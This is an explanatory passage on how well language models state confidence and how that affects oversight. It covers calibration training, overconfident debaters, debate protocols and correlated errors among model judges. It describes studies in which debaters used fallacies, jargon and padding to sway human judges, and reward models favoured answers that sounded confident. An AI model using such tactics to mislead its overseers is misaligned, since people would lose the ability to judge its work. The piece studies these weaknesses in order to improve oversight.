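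In one study, training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The model kept reporting the same few confidence values, but shifted between them enough to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

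Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence in each attempt with

½ × (share of attempts that were right) + ½ × (1 if this attempt was right, 0 if wrong)

If 20 of the 50 attempts were right, each right attempt gets a confidence of 0.7 and each wrong one gets 0.2. These average 0.4 over all the attempts, which matches the success rate. The researchers then train the model to copy the reasoning from only the right attempts, but the new confidences from all of them. They use equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, because otherwise 61% of the examples would have a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

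The table averages results over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds of reasoning and knowledge.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE (points) | AUROC | Other tests: ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 34 | 0.72 | 47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness | 32 | 0.73 | 52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 14 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.61 |
| Reward with Brier term | 14 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.69 |
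| CalibSFT, then reward with Brier term | 9 | 0.86 | 18 | 0.71 |

As in Damani and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correctness alone slightly reduced calibration error on the trained subject and increased it elsewhere. CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC when combined with four other methods of rewarding calibrated confidence, without reducing average accuracy, and it helped a smaller Gemma model.

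The narrow range of confidences is probably an obstacle, but not an insurmountable one, since the Brier term without CalibSFT still raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics in these final tests. CalibSFT also shows the model which of its own attempts were right, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the wider range. Even the best combination was off by 18 points on unfamiliar subjects, where AUROC improved only slightly.

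### Would this work for critics?

None of these studies trained a model to give calibrated confidence as a critic of other models' work. In all the reinforcement learning experiments, the assistant stated its confidence in its own answer. The same reward would make sense for a judge or critic if z recorded whether its verdict was right, but developers would need many cases where the correct verdict is known.

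Leng and colleagues retrained their reward model, which acts as a judge. A confident tone then affected its judgments less, but it was no better at choosing between answers without stated confidence (82% against 83%).

The closest test of a critic comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained a second copy of the pretrained Qwen model to read solutions from the correctness-only model and estimate the chance that each was right. This reviewer's ECE was 10 points on mathematics and 33 on other subjects, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55, barely better than chance. It gave no written critique and was trained on labelled solutions without reinforcement learning, so a critic trained with a Brier reward might do better. But developers who train a critic this way should expect its calibration to hold mainly on the kinds of work it was trained to review, and would need to test it separately on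 anything else.

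## What happens when another model argues against an overconfident one?

Prasad and Nguyen found that models raised their estimates of winning over the course of a debate, even though they heard objections to their case. Debates test whether a model that is too sure of a weak argument becomes less sure when another model points out the weakness, because each side can revise its estimate after hearing the other.

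The researchers' main experiment was the 60 debates between different models, in which each debater bet privately on winning after every speech it gave. They also ran sets of 60 debates in which models argued against copies of themselves. In one of these sets, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. In another test, they asked models facing a copy to think about how they might lose.

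| Debates | Mean bet, first round | Mean bet, last round | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 10.4 |
| Against a copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Against a copy, with the odds given as even | 50.0 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Against a copy, with a prompt to consider losing | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |

Half of the debaters must lose, so the average bet should be about 50. In debates between different models, it was 23 points too high in the first round and 33 points too high in the last. A debater may have good reason to become more confident if its opponent replies badly, but the opponent then has good reason to become less confident. Over many debates these changes should cancel out, but they didn't in any of the four rows.

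The third row is the clearest case of confidence escalation. The models first accepted that the odds were even, then moved away from the right answer as they argued.

Prompting the debaters to consider losing cut the rise in their bets from 11 points to 3, but those bets started at 67 and ended 20 points too high. The prompt seems to have kept the debaters from becoming much more confident as they argued, without correcting their initial overconfidence.

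### Can both sides reasonably expect to win?

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win. Prasad and Nguyen treat high confidence on both sides as a sign of overconfidence. In a single debate, it isn't necessarily one, because each debater bets before seeing its opponent's speech for that round and so has information that the other lacks.

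Suppose half of all speeches are strong and half are weak. A strong speech beats a weak one 90% of the time, and two speeches of equal strength have even chances. A debater that has just written a strong speech, and hasn't seen the other one, has a chance of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

After a weak speech, a debater's chance of winning is 0.3. In a quarter of debates, both speeches are strong and both debaters correctly bet 70, so the bets add up to 140. In another quarter, both speeches are weak and the bets add up to 60. The average bet across all debates is still 50, so it is better evidence of overconfidence than any single pair of bets.

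The 61.7% figure is also too high for calibrated debaters. When both sides bet above 75, only one can win. For the debaters to be right on at least 75% of these high bets overall, each such debate would have to be offset by at least two others in which only one side bet above 75 and that side won. Both sides could therefore be that confident in at most a third of debates, but they were in 37 out of 60. Even if exactly one side had bet above 75 and won in each of the other 23 debates, only 60 of the 97 high bets, or 62%, would have been right.

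### Sides, bets and juries

The debaters didn't choose their sides. A model told to argue for a motion and win may treat a high bet as part of its role, even when the bet is private. If so, the same model might bet much less on that side after reading the transcript as a neutral observer.

A debater's assigned side also gives it some information about its chances of winning. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), researchers measured what each model believed about subjective questions before having it debate them. The models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. Other things being equal, a debater arguing against its own view should bet a little lower.

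In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. That imbalance can't explain the high average bet, since every win for the opposition is a loss for the proposition. It makes the proposition's bets look worse, because even if every opposition debater had bet 100 in the last round, the proposition's bets would have averaged about 67, more than twice its win rate.

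Juries of language models decided who won, and their verdicts were not very reliable. This makes it hard to compare debaters' calibration, but it doesn't affect the average win rate, which is 50% because one side wins each debate. An unreliable jury is also a reason to bet closer to 50. If a jury picks the better case only 70% of the time, a debater that is certain it has the better case should bet 70.

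The betting scheme is a more serious complication because it could, in principle, raise the average bet without any overconfidence. Debaters played for tokens, and their payoff was linear in the size of the bet. If gains and losses are both proportional to the bet, a debater with a 55% chance of winning does best by betting 100, and one with a 45% chance does best by betting 0. Suppose debaters correctly estimate their chance of winning at 55% in nine debates out of ten and at 5% in the tenth. Their chances average 50%, but their most profitable bets average 90.

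The models probably didn't bet this way. When the odds were even, every bet had the same average return, yet the opening bets averaged 50.0, as we would expect if the models read the bet as a probability. Still, a request to gamble might encourage more extreme numbers than a plain question would, and a payoff based on the Brier score would have removed the incentive to exaggerate.

The ten models are also old, since the experiment dates from May 2025. Newer models are often better calibrated when they answer questions, but in a debate they would have to judge an opponent as well as their own work. The measured amount of overconfidence probably doesn't apply to them exactly.

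### Models that give way too easily

Language models also abandon correct answers when someone disagrees with them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues studied both stubbornness and excessive doubt in the same experiment, reported in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025).

The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it that another model had answered the same question, and stated that model's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. This adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the first model could see its own earlier answer or only a placeholder. A model that couldn't see its earlier answer was in effect answering the question anew, this time with the advice.

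The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, which they had rescaled to match its accuracy. They compared this with the confidence that an ideal reasoner would have. If the model gives its first answer probability p, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, the probability should become

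p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, but it should keep its answer.

| | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, over all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Confidence compared with the ideal, no advice | 21 points too high | about right |
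| Confidence compared with the ideal, supporting advice | 9 points too high | 5 points too high |
| Confidence compared with the ideal, opposing advice | 9 points too high | 30 points too low |

Seeing its own answer made the model much more confident, although this gave it no new information. Without any advice, it never changed an answer it could see.

Opposing advice had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect, after the researchers allowed for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. That boost and the overreaction to opposing advice partly cancelled out, so the model ended up only nine points too confident.

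An ideal reasoner keeps its answer whenever its confidence in that answer exceeds the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it needed far more confidence than an ideal reasoner would to keep that answer, which shows how strongly it overreacted.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma kept it more than half the time |
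|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip, so the model should have ignored it. Instead, the model usually switched its answer if its initial confidence was below 0.77. The change was abrupt, from nearly always switching just below this threshold to usually keeping its answer just above it.

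The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. The experiment tested older models on choices between two numbers, so it is better evidence that the two tendencies exist than of how strong they are in current systems.

### What makes a model dig in or give way?

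Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for why the model stuck to its first answer. One was that it copied the answer without reading the question again. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and the correct ones only 8.8% of the time, so it was still reading the question.

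Another possible explanation was that text in the conversation outweighs what a model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and supplied their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed fewer of the visible answers (17.2%) than of the hidden ones (33.2%).

The effect of showing the model its first answer disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from a different model. The model then changed its first answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that models rate an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn.

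A debater's transcript includes its own speeches, so the same tendency could explain part of the rise in bets that Prasad and Nguyen found. Researchers could test this directly by attributing the debater's speeches to another model before asking the debater who is winning. If the bets then stopped rising, the original rise would be due to the debater seeing the speeches as its own.

The opponent's role probably matters too. When an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees with a model, the disagreement is evidence that the model is wrong. A debater's opponent has to disagree whatever the truth is, so only the quality of its arguments is evidence. Merely being opposed therefore gives a debater no reason to lower its confidence or to raise it.

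Finally, the models in the latitude experiment were free to switch, whereas a debater has to keep defending its side. It can still lower its bet, but it has no chance to say it has changed its mind, and its instructions encourage it to look for reasons it is winning.

These differences make it unwise to describe a model as generally stubborn or compliant. The same reviewer could refuse to withdraw its own mistaken complaint about a program, then in a fresh conversation drop a correct complaint because another model disagreed. Developers who test for only one error could easily make the other worse. For example, hiding a model's earlier verdict removed its excess confidence when it received no advice, but left it 30 points underconfident when it received opposing advice.

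### Debate as a method of oversight

Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge work that is too difficult to check alone. Two models argue for different answers, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge picks the winner. The judge's decision can then serve as a reward for training. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones against a capable opponent.

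Debate between models doesn't depend on the debaters being well calibrated. Lawyers often overrate their chances too, but a court can still reach the right verdict if their arguments bring out the important facts. If debate works as intended, a debater can lose even while it is certain that it is winning.

Calibration becomes important when the debaters' confidence determines what happens next. Suppose a coding model and a reviewing model debate a code change, and the system stops the debate when either model estimates that it has probably lost. A coding model that overestimates its chances won't concede, so the debate continues at extra cost and the change doesn't get fixed. The model may also spend its remaining speeches on a point it has already lost instead of defending one that still matters.

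The overseer might instead call in a person whenever both sides are very confident. In Prasad and Nguyen's main experiment, a confidence threshold of 75 would have sent 37 of the 60 debates to a person, too many for this signal to do much to show which debates most needed attention.

A debater's assertiveness is useful evidence to the judge only if debaters are more assertive when they are right. If a debater sounds certain in 80% of the debates where its answer is right and in 80% of those where it is wrong, the judge should ignore its certainty. A judge that counts it as evidence will favour whichever model has the more assertive style.

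### Can confident arguments mislead the judge?

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) notes that language models can be very persuasive in one-on-one conversations, especially if they adapt their arguments to the person's background. In a debate, an opponent can answer such arguments, but things other than the evidence can still influence the judge.

In the debates on subjective questions, the second debater had an advantage when the two sides spoke in turn. This is a danger for judges that give too much weight to whatever contradicts their current view, though the result doesn't show that this tendency caused the advantage. Developers can reduce the problem by having both sides write at the same time or by running the debate in both orders.

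There is evidence that rhetoric can mislead human judges even when an opponent can reply. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built 68 debates from four detective stories. One model accused the true culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. Then 369 people each read one debate and picked a culprit, earning a bonus if they were right.

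In 64 of the debates, one side used a tactic intended to exploit a bias in the judge:

- It could build its case around information that the judge had already seen.
- It could use fallacies, such as presenting two explanations as the only possible ones.
- It could add professional-sounding jargon.
- It could make its argument longer with an extra supporting reason.

The researchers had the right side use each tactic in some debates and the wrong side use it in others. On average, the tactics shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

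If an honest debater would otherwise win 55% of the time, a shift of 8.6 points toward its opponent would make it lose more often than it wins. But the researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six model judges and had not pushed any of them the other way. The 8.6-point figure therefore measures the effect of tactics selected because they worked, and an average debater's rhetoric probably has less effect. Training that rewards a debater for winning would similarly select for tactics that work.

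The experiment never let both sides use a tactic at once. Trained debaters would probably both learn to use them, and the effects might then largely cancel out. None of the tactics consisted simply of sounding certain. Jargon comes closest, but the estimate for jargon alone was too imprecise to establish an effect. Leng and colleagues tested stated certainty more directly, and the reward models they studied often chose a worse answer after a line expressing high confidence was added to it.

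Judges' opinions of argument quality may not help them much either. In the debates on subjective questions, models were less persuasive overall when they argued against their own beliefs, yet those arguments tended to receive higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. Similar pressures can arise when several model judges discuss a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that a judge with a dominant tone may win the others over with a plausible fallacy, or that the judges may organise the discussion around the first strong claim. The researchers propose these as explanations for unreliable verdicts and support them with selected cases.

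### People who check an answer they already expect to be right

A human judge may be biased before a debate begins, because people usually know that a capable model tends to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Confirmation Bias*. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Few of the freelancers had expertise in these subjects.

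For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 to help them check the answer.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They moved less strongly towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. In difficult subjects, non-experts can easily miss such evidence because they don't know where to look.

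Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so people could have done at least as well by accepting all of its answers without doing any research. For questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers came closer to debate. Participants talked to GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also saw a short AI-written argument for each option. Those without the arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75%. Those with the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

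Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds, in which an opponent can point the judge to evidence that a web search misses. Their results are therefore a warning about judges rather than a test of debate itself. They do suggest, as a precaution, not telling the judge which answer the system being overseen prefers. This is easy in an experiment but harder in ordinary use. For example, someone reviewing a change that a coding assistant has just proposed already knows that the assistant thinks it is correct.

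They also recommend comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answers. Many debate experiments assign the model to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers to the model scores only 50%. When the model is right 75% of the time, as here, a judge has to beat 75% before there is evidence that the debate helped.

### Making one side state probabilities

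Some debates are hard to judge because neither side can find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a question into 20 difficult subclaims, one of which is false. Its opponent may be sure there is a mistake somewhere but have no practical way to find it. In an ordinary debate, the opponent has nothing specific to attack and can lose even though it is right.

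In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's role. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and the debate continues until a person can judge what remains.

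In the example above, the estimator can give low probabilities to several subclaims without knowing which one is false. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is unreasonable. If the prover can't find the mistake either, it has no reliable way to show this and loses, so the uncertainty counts against the side that produced an argument nobody can check.

The method rewards good probabilities more directly than Prasad and Nguyen's bets do. If an estimator rates a sound subclaim too low, the prover can point out the error, and if it rates false subclaims too high, it lets a bad argument through. In an ordinary debate, by contrast, a model can say it is 95% sure of winning without affecting the debate.

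The protocol also requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims should not greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 20 independent steps all hold. Its probability is about 0.82 (0.99²⁰) if each step has a 0.99 chance of holding, but about 0.36 if each has a 0.95 chance. A model that assigns 0.99 to each step when the correct probability is 0.95 would therefore accept a conclusion that is probably false.

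This example also shows that the requirement can exclude some correct arguments, because the protocol will reject an argument that depends on a long chain of steps if the prover can't find a more stable way to make the case. For a change to a program, a stable case might consist of many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Instability doesn't help a dishonest prover, because the guarantee against false claims holds without the stability condition.

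Brown-Cohen and colleagues show mathematically that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An earlier version of their paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and they corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

These results are proofs about idealised players and include no experiments with language models. The proof that a suitable estimator exists builds one for a particular prover by repeatedly playing that prover against itself, so developers might have to retrain the estimator whenever the prover changes. The estimator would also have to give finer and more varied probabilities than models usually state. A model that gave 0.9 to nearly every subclaim, true or false, would let through many of the arguments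 the protocol is meant to stop.

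## Do several overconfident models correct one another?

If one judge seems unreliable, an overseer can query several and check whether they agree. Their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right if each judge is usually right, and weaker evidence if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and three judges pick the same one. If the judges err independently, each multiplies the odds of that answer by p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's chance of being right. If p is 0.8, each judge multiplies the odds by 4, and together they raise them from 1:1 to 64:1, a probability of 98.5%. If p is 0.6, the three raise the odds to about 3.4:1, or 77%. If the judges share all their errors, the second and third provide no further evidence.

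| Each judge's real chance of being right | Agreement justifies, if errors are independent | Agreement justifies, if all errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.5% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 60% |

An overseer that believes a stated confidence of 0.8 and treats the judges as independent arrives at 98.5% confidence. If the judges are right only 60% of the time but their errors are independent, that is 21 percentage points too high. If they are well calibrated but make the same errors, it is 18 points too high. If they are overconfident and also make the same errors, it is 38 points too high, so calibrating each judge removes only part of the excess.

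Even partial overlap between judges makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose three judges, each right 60% of the time, always give the same answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the rest. When all three agree, they are right only about 64% of the time, because most of their agreement comes from the half where they always give the same answer.

Agreement among judges is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers, provided the judges' mistakes are scattered among them. Suppose three independent judges each have a 60% chance of correctly answering a question with four options, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. If all three agree, 97% confidence in their answer is justified.

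### Do models make the same mistakes?

Models that get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer, and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) they did so 87% of the time on average. If 87% of mistaken judges in the four-option example chose the same wrong answer, their agreement would justify 84% confidence instead of 97%. That still assumes the judges don't tend to fail on the same questions, but the three code reviewers of SWE-bench Pro patches seemed to fail on the same ones.

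In the same test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors. A vote can also be less accurate than its best member because the other members are weaker. If three independent models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. But with 15 models, independent errors should mostly cancel out. If 15 independent models were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right on 95% of two-option questions. So shared errors are probably the main reason for the gap, unless most of the models were very weak.

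The paper also reports that on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because on four-option questions at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Models' forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging three forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites earlier research and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. At 0.2, three people's forecasts would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

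Some of the 0.77 may not reflect a shared flaw. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, even two perfect forecasters make the same errors, because both would give a 30% chance to some events that then happen. The comparison with people is more informative, though people answering the same questions would be a better benchmark than a range from other studies.

Using more capable models doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers than less accurate ones do. Models from the same developer or with shared components also agreed more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, even though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

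### Judges favour models that resemble them

Agreement alone is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. If two models are each 90% accurate and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

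For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to an option, and add up these products over all the options. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Its average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. For independent models, the expected agreement is

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and m is the number of options. The similarity score is then

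(A − E)/(1 − E)

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. E is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so an observed agreement of 0.76 gives a similarity of 0.5. A similarity of zero means that the models agree only as often as independent models would. This measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike simpler measures that record only whether each model was right.

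Goel and colleagues used it to test whether judges favour similar models. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Accuracy on the free-text answers may have been different, but choosing from options is usually easier, so this judge probably accepted many wrong answers.

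Some of the correlation arises because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all nine remained statistically significant. The control used multiple-choice accuracy, so real differences in the quality of the free-text answers might explain part of the remaining correlation. The most likely explanation for the rest is that judges miss mistakes they would have made themselves.

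Developers often avoid using a model to judge its own answers, but a different model with the same blind spots can be nearly as lenient. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Three stronger judges would each be right more often than three weaker ones, but their agreement would add less evidence beyond a single judge's verdict.

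### When should the more confident model count for more?

A plain vote gives every answer equal weight, regardless of confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that a group does better if its more confident members have more influence. In the debates they study, several copies of a model answer the same question without being assigned sides, read one another's answers, and can revise their own before a final vote.

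The theorem uses a simplified model of such a debate. Each debater keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of its total tally. Each debater gives an answer chosen at random in proportion to these beliefs. All debaters then add one to the matching tally for each answer they receive.

Suppose five debaters each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. On average, three name the right answer and two name the wrong one, so the tallies grow to 6 and 4, and the belief in the right answer stays at 60%. An earlier result that Zhu and colleagues build on shows more generally that plain debate in this model neither helps nor hurts on average.

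Now let the debaters add the speaker's confidence to the tally instead of adding one. If S is the total tally before the round, p is the belief in the right answer, W is the total confidence that the speakers express, and q is the share of it behind the right answer, the new belief is

(Sp + Wq)/(S + W)

This is a weighted average of p and q, so the belief rises whenever q is greater than p. Zhu and colleagues assume that all the debaters hold the same beliefs, that everyone hears everyone else, and that confidence is positively correlated with correctness. They take the last assumption to mean that right answers' expected share of the total confidence is at least p, and sometimes larger. They conclude that the group's average belief in the right answer never falls and sometimes rises.

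If right answers in the example have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, one round raises the average belief from 60% to about 65%. If the confidences are 0.99 and 0.97, the condition still holds, but the average belief rises to only 60.2%.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, and these can differ. Suppose two debaters start with a tally of one for each of two answers. Right answers have a confidence of either 1 or 0.02, with equal probability, which averages 0.51, and wrong answers always have a confidence of 0.5. This satisfies the condition, yet the average belief in the right answer falls from 50% to 49.0%. The conclusion follows from a stronger condition, that right answers are more likely than wrong ones to have a confidence above any given level.

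A more practical problem is that the condition has to hold for the question under debate. A model can have a good AUROC on a whole test because it is less confident on hard questions than on easy ones. But if all its copies state the same confidence on a question, weighting by confidence gives the same result as a plain vote. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, the copies that choose it may well be the most confident, and weighting then makes the result worse.

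Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of other models, rather than relying on the confidence that models ordinarily state. The training raised AUROC from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average accuracy over six tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
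| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Separate answers and a majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |

The trained debaters beat the vote by one to two and a half points. Training itself could explain some of this gain, so the researchers also trained models to combine answers without any reward for calibrated confidence. When both kinds of debate started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The gains are modest, and the theorem does not cover untrained models whose confidence barely varies.

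### Ten copies of a small model

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests debate without such training. In each debate, ten copies of the same model argued over three rounds, and the most common final answer was taken as the result. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. They answered arithmetic problems with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and questions from five difficult subjects, such as college physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard).

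The table compares the accuracy of debate, in percent, with that of two controls. In one, ten copies revised their own answers over the same number of rounds as the debate, without seeing one another's, and then voted. In the other, each copy read other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems before revising its answer.

| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Working alone, then voting |
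|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate usually compares well with a single attempt, but the copies that worked alone did better than debate in every row. The differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Debate also processed two to three times as much text as the copies that worked alone. On MMLU-Hard, one copy of Qwen with room to check its work reached 66.7%, using about a twenty-eighth of the text the debate needed.

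Debate made the Ministral copies much less accurate on the arithmetic problems but barely changed their confidence. After debating, they reported an average confidence of 98.1%, although only 14.4% of their individual answers were right. Copies that worked alone reported an average confidence of 97.9% and were right 37.3% of the time.

Qwen's confidence on MMLU-Hard was only 1.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after debate, compared with 4.2 points when it worked alone. The difference also shrank in the other five comparisons. An overseer who weighted the Qwen debaters' final answers by confidence would raise the share of weight behind right answers from 59.9% to 60.3%. Zhu and colleagues' condition would hold on average, but with almost no benefit.

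Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the smaller confidence gap to conformity. But in their control, reading reasoning about unrelated problems shrank the gap by about as much, which makes this explanation doubtful. Extra text in the prompt may be enough to make the confidence less informative, regardless of the text's source or topic.

The confidence scores carried little information even before the debate. Between 79% and 96% of the first-round scores on the arithmetic problems were exactly 100. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every copy stated the same confidence.

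### How wrong answers spread

Debate also made the team lose right answers it already had. On the arithmetic problems, a Ministral copy that held a right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. In 100 cases, the team failed after debating but succeeded when its members worked alone. At least one copy had the right answer before the discussion in 96 of those cases, and most copies had it in 56.

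When the Ministral copies worked alone, the share of problems that at least one of them got right rose from 57% to 67% over the three rounds. When they debated, the share fell to 53%. Guessing hardly affects these figures, since the answers are large numbers.

The same measure is misleading on MMLU-Hard. Even more right answers went unused there when the Llama copies worked alone. At least one copy was right on 89% of questions, but the vote was right on 48%. However, the questions have four options, so ten blind guessers would include a right answer 94% of the time. A right answer that lost the vote may therefore have been a lucky guess rather than knowledge that the group failed to use.

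A limit of 350 tokens per turn may also partly explain Ministral's collapse in arithmetic. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, most of Ministral's debate answers were cut off, and debate scored 26 points below working alone. Raising the limit reduced the gap to 3 points. Nearly all the arithmetic answers were complete, but the limit may still have hurt the reasoning in them.

These results come from small, identical models with no assigned roles, and the researchers don't claim that the results apply to every kind of team. In a preliminary test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the most common answer 95% of the time, compared with 73% for the small model. Larger models may not lose more from debate, though, because following the majority does less harm when the majority is usually right.

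Many automated systems have a worker and one or more checkers instead of a group of equals. A fault gets through these systems when every checker approves it. If two checkers, each working alone, would accept 30% of faulty changes to a program, then 9% of faulty changes pass both when their errors are independent, and 30% do when they miss exactly the same faults.

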